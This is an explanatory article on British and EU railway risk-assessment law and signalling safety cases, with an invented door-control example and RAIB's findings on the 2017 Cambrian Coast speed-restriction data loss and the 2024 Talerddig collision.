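| Accident to which the failure could directly lead | Typical extent | Maximum failure rate of the function |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Affects a large number of people and causes multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ per operating hour |
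| Critical | Affects a very small number of people and causes at least one death | 10⁻⁷ per operating hour |

A proposer who meets the relevant target does not have to reduce the risk from that failure any further. The targets apply only under certain conditions:

- The hazard comes from the failure of a function in an electrical, electronic or programmable electronic system. A cracked wheel or a broken door hinge is outside their scope, and nobody may use them as overall targets for a national railway.
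- The proposer is relying on explicit risk estimation. ORR specifies that the estimate must be quantitative. If a code of practice or reference system already covers the hazard, the proposer need not make this calculation.
- The failure has a credible potential to cause the accident *directly*, without any further failure. If a barrier outside the system also has to fail, the proposer may use a less demanding target after showing that the barrier provides the same level of safety.

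The most credible unsafe consequence determines which target applies. In the SIL table of EN 50129, a rate of 10⁻⁹ falls in the SIL 4 band and 10⁻⁷ in the SIL 2 band, so the judgement about which consequence is most credible greatly affects the cost of development.

As with a SIL, the proposer must control systematic faults as well as meet the numerical target. It must use recognised processes suited to that target, and pass the application conditions to whoever integrates the equipment into the railway.

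These are the strictest targets that a country can normally require for mutual recognition. If a country needs a lower failure rate to maintain its existing level of safety, it can demand one through a formally notified national rule. A proposer can use a less strict target for a particular hazard by showing that it would still maintain the country's existing level of safety.

### From safety requirements to a declaration

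The measures that the proposer selects become *safety requirements*, and each organisation must demonstrate that it has met the requirements it is responsible for. If a manufacturer relies on a measure that only the train operator can take, the two must agree to transfer the hazard to the operator. The hazard stays open until the operator has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution. If a test reveals a new hazard, the proposer returns to the risk assessment.

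Meanwhile, an independent *assessment body* examines how the proposer applied the process and whether the results are suitable. The proposer normally appoints this body and may choose a team within its own company. ORR looks for assessors who have separate line management, were not involved in developing the safety measures and are free from undue commercial influence.

The assessment body sets out its checks, any failures to comply and its conclusions in a *safety assessment report*. The proposer may disagree with the report but must document why. The proposer then signs a declaration that it has controlled all identified hazards and their risks to an acceptable level. The assessment body does not accept the risk on the proposer's behalf, so the proposer remains responsible for a bad decision.

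### Does the method satisfy Britain's ALARP duty?

With explicit estimation, British proposers apply the 1974 Act's test of reasonable practicability directly. Codes of practice and reference systems are harder to reconcile with that test because, under the regulation, a risk is acceptable once they cover the hazard. For example, if a train door meets every standard but a cheap sensor would make it safer, the Act might require the sensor even though the regulation requires no further analysis.

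ORR says that a proposer who correctly applies the principles to every hazard and puts suitable controls in place should have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. ORR will not normally ask for more evidence. It also expects a court to find a risk assessment made under the method "suitable and sufficient" for domestic law. In the 2013 comparison of the method with the Yellow Book, Bearfield likewise treated ALARP as aligned with the European principles.

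The Common Safety Method and the Yellow Book both allow engineers to rely on good practice where it settles the question. A reference system must be one that would still gain approval today, which prevents a proposer from copying an outdated design. The main difference is that the Common Safety Method works mainly hazard by hazard and has no "intolerable" region, whereas the Yellow Book applied its three regions to total risk.

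ORR's answer probably holds for most projects, but this isn't guaranteed. The prediction about courts concerns the duty to *assess* risk, which is separate from the duty to *reduce* it, and ORR says that the method does not replace other safety law. SCSC's *ALARP* (2018) points out that, under section 40 of the Act, the accused in a prosecution must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. A company would be taking a legal risk if it knew about the cheap sensor and rejected it only because no standard required it. Dacre and Lane also warn that people rarely write codes of practice solely to control hazards, and that often nobody has recorded which rule controls which hazard. The proposer has to establish that link before relying on the code.

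### The law in late 2026

Regulation 402/2013, as amended in 2015, remains in force in the EU. The EU Agency for Railways (ERA) publishes guidance on it, including its design targets, in *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*. ERA has also begun work on possible reforms. *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025) introduced this work as a vision document.

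Great Britain kept the regulation and its design targets after leaving the EU, with two important changes. First, British and EU assessment bodies no longer recognise each other's reports, so a supplier with a British report on a new train system needs another assessment for the EU market. Assessment bodies within the UK must still accept each other's reports if the conditions of use are the same and the risk acceptance criteria are equivalent.

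Second, British proposers lost the *relaxed criteria*. Article 12 allows a proposer who does not need recognition elsewhere to agree with the national safety authority to use an assessment body that does not meet some formal requirements, provided that the body is competent, independent and impartial. In Britain, a significant change now needs a fully qualified assessment body even if it affects only one local line.

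In 2025 ORR reviewed ROGS and the Common Safety Methods for the government and found that ROGS was working well. It plans to publish amended guidance, including advice on digital technology, by the end of 2026 (*Impact of ROGS*). The catalogue entry for RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) mentions an updated regulation expected towards the end of 2026, but in its summary of the review ORR proposes legal amendments only to ROGS. ORR (2026) says the Railways Bill, which will reorganise the industry, does not directly affect its role as safety regulator.

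### Who approves a train?

A new train has to satisfy technical rules as well as the risk management process, and different bodies check them.

| Task | Great Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Check the main technical specifications | Approved body | Notified body |
| Check national technical rules | Designated body | Designated body |
| Check risk management | Assessment body | Assessment body |
| Authorise the train | ORR | ERA or the national safety authority |
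| Check that the train suits its route | Train operator | Train operator |

The main technical specifications are National Technical Specification Notices in Great Britain and Technical Specifications for Interoperability in the EU. One company can carry out several of the checks if it meets the criteria for each. ORR could legally act as the assessment body for a train, but does not intend to.

When the law requires an authorisation, ORR receives the safety assessment report with the technical file. It must accept the proposer's declaration unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. ORR therefore relies heavily on the earlier checks instead of repeating the risk assessment. Authorisation does not establish that a train is safe on a particular line. An operator that buys an authorised train becomes the proposer of a new change, and must check that the train is compatible with the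 route and can join its existing operations safely.

In the EU, the manufacturer or other applicant must also show how it identified all the requirements the train has to meet, and an assessment body checks that work. The European Commission wants to simplify vehicle authorisation to reduce costs and delays. UNIFE (2026), the association of European rail suppliers, supports the aim but warns that the proposed amendments could conflict with the EU's wider railway legislation.

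### An illustration: new door controls

The following example is invented, including its figures. A British train operator wants to save time at stations. On its existing trains, drivers press a button to release the doors. A new computer-based controller will release them automatically once the train has stopped at a platform.

The operator is the proposer. A failure could kill a passenger, and automatic release is new to the company, so it treats the change as significant and appoints an assessment body. Its hazard record includes three hazards:

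| Hazard | Principle | Main safety requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closing door injures a passenger | Code of practice: the European standard for train doors | Closing force stays within the standard's limit | Force measurements on the modified train |
| The train leaves with someone trapped in a door | Reference system: a fleet with the same doors and similar platforms | The train cannot draw power until sensors detect that every door has closed | Incident records from the other fleet, tests with trapped objects |
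| The doors release while the train is moving | Explicit risk estimation | The function fails no more than 10⁻⁷ times per operating hour | Fault analysis, software records, track tests |

For the third hazard, the team decides that the most credible result is one or two passengers falling as the train pulls into a platform. This would be a critical accident, so the 10⁻⁷ target applies. If the team had expected many deaths, the target would have been a hundred times stricter.

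The design has two lines of defence. The controller should release the doors only when the train has stopped, and a separate relay should block any release above walking pace. The controller wrongly commands a release 10⁻⁵ times per hour. The relay fails 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, and nobody notices until the next test. If technicians test it every 10,000 operating hours, a cautious estimate of the rate at which both defences fail is:

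10⁻⁵ × 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is twice the permitted rate. Testing the relay every 1,000 hours reduces the result to 2 × 10⁻⁸, which meets the target. The operator makes the shorter interval a safety requirement, and the maintenance company agrees to carry out the tests.

The assessment body then finds from the wiring that the controller and the relay take their speed reading from the same sensor. If that sensor wrongly reads zero, both defences will allow the doors to release on a moving train. The sensor does this once in a million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour), which is ten times the target rate. Testing the relay more often would not reduce this rate. The arithmetic in the original calculation was correct, but the calculation wrongly assumed that the two defences would fail independently.

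The operator gives the relay its own sensor on another axle and adds it to the regular test. With both sensors included, the estimate is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers repeat the track tests with each sensor disconnected in turn, and the doors stay locked. The assessment body records the fault and its correction, and concludes that the operator applied the process properly and that the results are suitable.

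The operator signs its declaration. If the modified train needs a new authorisation, the operator sends the safety assessment report to ORR with the results of the technical checks. If not, it keeps the declaration in its records. In either case, the hazard record becomes part of the operator's safety management system. If doors were reported to release early, the operator would have to reopen the third entry in that record.

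## How well have signalling safety cases worked in practice?

Few signalling safety cases are public, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from worked examples and investigations of failures. The examples below cover familiar equipment on a new line and a new tool for checking designs. The longest account is of the Cambrian lines in Wales, where a system with a dangerous design fault passed every stage of approval.

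### Axle counters at Sheerness

Appendix E of the Yellow Book's fourth issue describes the resignalling of the Sheerness branch in Kent. Most of the equipment was conventional, but the project still needed its own safety case because axle counters were new to the scheme.

An axle counter detects trains by counting the wheels that enter and leave a section of track. A conventional track circuit detects a train for as long as it is in the section, because its wheels connect the rails electrically. If someone resets an axle counter to zero while a train is standing in the section, the section can appear clear. Equipment with a good record elsewhere can therefore bring a new hazard to a line, and controlling that hazard depends on local staff and procedures as well as on the product.

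### Proving that interlocking data are safe

Most computer interlockings on British main lines are Solid State Interlockings. They all run the same core program, but each site has its own data, which set the conditions for moving points and clearing signals. Engineers check and test these data by hand, which can take weeks.

SafeCap is a software tool that checks the data by mathematical proof. An interlocking may have around 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to test one by one. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, explain how SafeCap avoids this. For each safety property, such as "points move only when the track over them is clear", it tries to prove that each change of state the data allow cannot break the property. If the property holds when the system starts and no change can break it, it always holds. With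 about 50 properties and 10,000 possible changes, this takes some 500,000 small proofs, nearly all of which the tool completes automatically.

SafeCap's developers had used it to check 26 real interlockings by 2022, six as trials and 20 for live projects. In the trials, SafeCap consistently found known errors within minutes, including some that engineers had planted. It also found data that were safe only because of a rule elsewhere in the layout, which a later designer might change without realising the effect.

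At that time SafeCap only supplemented manual checks. To let it replace some of them, Iliasov and colleagues were developing a safety case with two arguments. The argument for the tool uses risk assessment, while the argument for the properties traces each one to an accepted signalling principle. The second argument matters because a proof covers only the properties that somebody has written down, and the design for the Cambrian lines lacked a property that nobody had written down.

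### The missing speed restrictions

The Cambrian lines, which run from Shrewsbury to the Welsh coast, have used ETCS without lineside signals since 2011, as a pilot for the rest of Britain. A computer called the radio block centre (RBC) sends each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions through a separate subsystem, GEST, which passes them to the RBC and displays them on a screen. Ansaldo STS, later part of Hitachi STS, supplied the equipment.

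In October 2017 there were seven temporary restrictions, all on the Cambrian Coast line. They slowed trains near level crossings so that people had time to see them coming. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the official investigator, reconstructed how all seven disappeared. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) has the following sequence:

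- **19 October, just after 23:00:** a train requested part of a movement authority that it had already given up. The RBC restarted itself, as its designers intended when such conflicts arose. The restart erased the temporary restrictions from its memory. GEST should have sent them again but didn't.
- **About 23:19:** the signallers' screen showed all the restrictions in place, and the button for returning the RBC to service was active. The signallers resumed normal working.
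- **20 October, from 07:17:** three trains ran over the affected line. Their drivers reported nothing, although drivers are supposed to know the restrictions from weekly notices.
- **About 10:02:** a fourth train ran at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction on the approach to a level crossing. Its driver then reported a fault with the speed display.
- **15:50:** normal service resumed. Staff had deleted GEST's database, entered the restrictions again by hand and sent a test train to confirm that they were reaching the driver.

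No accident resulted. The restart itself was nothing unusual, as the RBC was restarting this way 10 to 12 times a year.

### The safety argument and its missing claim

The European specifications required ETCS to keep trains within their speed limits to SIL 4, with no exception for temporary restrictions. Permanent limits met this requirement because engineers had validated them before the line opened and stored them in memory that survived a restart. The system had to reload temporary restrictions from GEST, which Ansaldo had designed only to SIL 2. Ansaldo therefore relied on a further check by the signallers, who had to compare the screen with a printed list of restrictions after each restart before letting trains run.

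In the claim-and-evidence form of GSN, the argument might look like this:

- **Top claim:** after a restart, the RBC holds the correct temporary restrictions, to SIL 4.
  - **Claim 1:** GEST sends the RBC a correct copy. *Evidence:* development to SIL 2.
  - **Claim 2:** if GEST fails to do so, the signallers will notice before trains run. *Evidence:* the procedure for comparing the screen with the printed list.
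  - **Claim 3:** no single failure can both stop the upload and make the screen look correct. *Evidence:* none.

Much depended on claim 3, as a rough calculation shows. The specification allowed the core hazard of ETCS to occur at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour for each train. A SIL 2 function may fail between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ times per hour. To meet the specification, the signallers could miss no more than one failure in 50 at the lower failure rate, or one in 500 at the higher. They could not catch that many, however careful they were, if the screen was wrong whenever the upload failed.

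The screen was wrong because the same software passed restrictions to the RBC and compared what the RBC reported with what the signallers had entered. GEST's server ran several *threads*, parts of a program that work side by side. One thread exchanged messages with the RBC and another with the signallers' screen. The *Operation thread* linked them and did both jobs.

When the Operation thread stopped, the RBC received no restrictions. The screen was designed to update only when that thread reported a change, so it kept showing the restrictions from before the restart. The other two threads still exchanged messages every half second, so the alarms on their data links did not go off. Ansaldo had provided no alarm for the Operation thread.

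There were two small signs of trouble. An "unknown exception" message appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked, and neither the signallers' training nor the manual explained it. On the signallers' screen, the green flags marking the restrictions came back all at once instead of one by one, but the signallers' procedure did not require them to watch the flags return.

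RAIB found that either separate data paths for the upload and the display or a monitor on the Operation thread would have prevented the incident.

### Why the thread stopped

RAIB concluded that the cause was probably a corrupted database. GEST stored each restriction in two forms with the same identity code, one giving its location in kilometres and the other its distance from a beacon on the track. In laboratory tests, engineers found that if the codes no longer matched, the Operation thread stopped when it loaded the data. This would happen when one GEST server took over from the other, possibly long before the next RBC restart. Trains would continue to receive the correct restrictions until that restart.

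Improvised tests on the day of the incident support this explanation. A second server produced the "unknown exception" message after receiving a copy of the first server's data, and the first server restarted correctly once staff had cleared its database. However, clearing the database destroyed the best evidence, and the system overwrote its event logs. RAIB could not rule out a different software fault, electromagnetic interference, a power problem or a timing error, or establish how the data became corrupted. Its criticism of the design still applies, because the signallers' check would have failed whatever had stopped the thread.

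### How the system gained approval

Ansaldo's engineers recognised that GEST might display the wrong restrictions. They wrote a safety requirement that the screen must always agree with the RBC, but did not specify a separate data path for the display. Engineers in France prepared the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain wrote the software. RAIB thought the Spanish team probably did not know that the two functions had to be independent. The test for the safety requirement did not cover a stopped thread, and Ansaldo could not produce any written analysis of that failure.

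GEST also had no generic product safety case, which covers reusable equipment. Ansaldo had adapted GEST from software for a Spanish high-speed line, for use on both the Cambrian lines and the LGV Est high-speed line in France. The Cambrian safety documents started from the French version and analysed how the Cambrian version differed. They stated that the French version met its safety requirements and achieved SIL 2, but did not mention that its design was unfinished. Network Rail, the owner of the Cambrian lines, countersigned the GEST safety report.

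Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor (ISA), noticed part of the problem. It had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version and raised this as a category 1 observation, its most serious kind. Ansaldo replied that there was no product safety case because the French railway, SNCF, had not required one, and sent SNCF's review of a document covering the whole French signalling system. SNCF had raised five issues relevant to GEST, all of which the French project had closed. Lloyd's Register Rail took this as evidence of an independent assessment with no significant issues left, and closed its observation.

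The French design then changed because track maintenance staff on LGV Est operated the GEST terminals, away from the signallers' control centre. After every restart, the signallers would have had to ask them to check the restrictions. To avoid this, the project stored the restrictions in RBC memory that survived a restart, and managed them to SIL 4. The change also happened to remove the weakness. Ansaldo could have made the same change on the Cambrian lines but thought it unnecessary because it trusted the signallers' check.

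Hitachi later told RAIB that a product safety case for GEST would have been impossible to write because the subsystem used a commercially available hardware and software platform. The safety analysis was in the generic application case instead. RAIB judged that analysis an inadequate substitute because it did not identify the integrity needed for storing the restrictions and reloading them after a restart. RAIB believed a rigorous product safety case or equivalent would probably have exposed the fault.

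RAIB has the stronger argument. A commercial platform may make some evidence hard to obtain, but Ansaldo could still have traced which functions shared a thread in its own software. A product safety case might not have helped, though. It might have correctly reported that GEST met SIL 2, but it would also have needed an application condition warning users that they could not treat the screen as an independent check on the upload.

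The notified body and Network Rail also had roles in approval. The notified body did not have to examine in detail how GEST worked, because the European technical specifications did not cover it. Network Rail, as the client, reviewed the safety case and the requirements, and RAIB concluded that it should have recognised their shortcomings. Network Rail had little experience of ETCS. It hired contractors who had more and set up expert review groups, but asked neither those groups nor the ISA to examine GEST's requirements critically.

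### A failure of the standards, or a failure to follow them?

Most of the mistakes were departures from the standards. EN 50129 already required designers to look for single failures that could defeat a safety function, and it provided for product safety cases. EN 50128 gave the client a significant role in developing the requirements. The incident therefore does not show that a project that followed the standards properly would have produced the same fault.

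Relying on the standards has a weakness, because they cannot ensure that anyone thinks of the relevant failure. The ISA found that a document was missing and accepted another in its place without establishing how thoroughly SNCF had examined GEST. In RAIB's announcement of the findings, Simon French, then its chief inspector, compared the parts of a digital system to "black boxes". Engineers may not fully understand how each box can fail, particularly if they bought it off the shelf or took it from another application.

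One investigated failure is also not enough to estimate a failure rate. At 10 restarts a year, the RBC would have restarted more than 60 times from its commissioning in March 2011 to October 2017. Dividing one failure by that number would be misleading, because RAIB chose to investigate this restart after it went wrong, and earlier failures may have gone unnoticed. The result also wouldn't apply to signalling systems with different designs.

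### What changed afterwards

Staff at Machynlleth first responded by entering every restriction by hand after a restart and sending a test train. They later replaced this procedure with a second, deliberate restart and an independent check of the data log. Maintenance staff also began checking every day that trains were receiving the restrictions.

RAIB made five recommendations. According to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023), ORR had closed three of them by June 2023. It closed the other two in March 2024, according to Stewart's letter from ORR to RAIB, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2024).

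| Recommendation | For | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create a mandatory safety assurance procedure for clients buying high-integrity software | Network Rail | Closed by June 2023; led to a new RSSB standard, RIS 0745, on applying the European standards |
| 2. Review how the company designs, validates and documents such software | Hitachi STS | Closed by June 2023 |
| 3. Improve how the industry records and shares lessons from software failures | Network Rail | Closed in March 2024; RSSB published a library of case studies, mainly from other industries |
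| 4. Preserve data needed to investigate future failures on the Cambrian lines | Network Rail, with Hitachi STS | Closed by June 2023 |
| 5. Provide a SIL 4 technical solution for restoring temporary restrictions | Hitachi STS | Closed in March 2024; in use since May 2022 |

"Closed" means that ORR has seen evidence of action, or a justification for taking none. It doesn't prove that a new procedure works. The evidence is strongest for recommendation 5, because Hitachi changed the design. The RBC now keeps temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart, and tests showed that the 2017 failure could no longer occur. Stewart notes that these tests were only a small part of the case for the software's integrity. Most of that case rests on compliance with EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, which an independent body assessed and a Network Rail panel reviewed.

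The operator of HS1, the high-speed line to the Channel Tunnel, also checked whether its Ansaldo equipment could fail in the same way. It concluded that the equipment could not, because the interlockings themselves store the restrictions and send their status to the signallers' display after a restart.

RAIB reminded ISAs and assessment bodies to establish the scope and depth of another organisation's review before accepting its conclusions. Ricardo, the successor to Lloyd's Register Rail, said it had revised its process to look for written assumptions and evidence that projects had met every safety requirement.

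### The collision at Talerddig

On 21 October 2024, two trains collided head-on near Talerddig, on another part of the Cambrian lines, and one passenger died. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) reports that one train failed to stop in a passing loop on slippery rails and ran about 1,080 metres too far, into the path of the other. The automatic sander on the train that overran should have improved its grip but did not work, probably because of electrical faults. The driver did not activate the emergency sander.

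RAIB (2026) found that the signalling's designers had assumed trains would brake at a predictable rate with "normal" grip. Because ETCS supervises speed continuously, the project also accepted shorter safety margins beyond stopping points and did not carry out detailed assessments of the risk of trains overrunning those points. But the line's class 158 trains could not reliably brake at the assumed rate on a typical damp autumn morning without sand. The safety margins therefore depended on the sanders, and RAIB found no evidence that any of the companies directly involved had recognised this.

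The operator's routine test did not reveal the electrical faults either, because its test button powered the sander through a separate circuit. If the signalling engineers had identified working sanders as a condition of their safety case, the operator would have had a reason to test the whole system more thoroughly.

RAIB called the mismatch between the signalling and train safety models a "possible" underlying factor, which is less certain than its "probable" explanation of the 2017 database fault. It recommended that Network Rail review the assumptions used to justify simple overrun assessments on the Cambrian lines, and improve overrun protection in future train control systems. RAIB has begun a preliminary examination of an ETCS failure near Welshpool on 15 September 2026. It classes this as a "wrong side" failure, meaning one that leaves the railway less safe.
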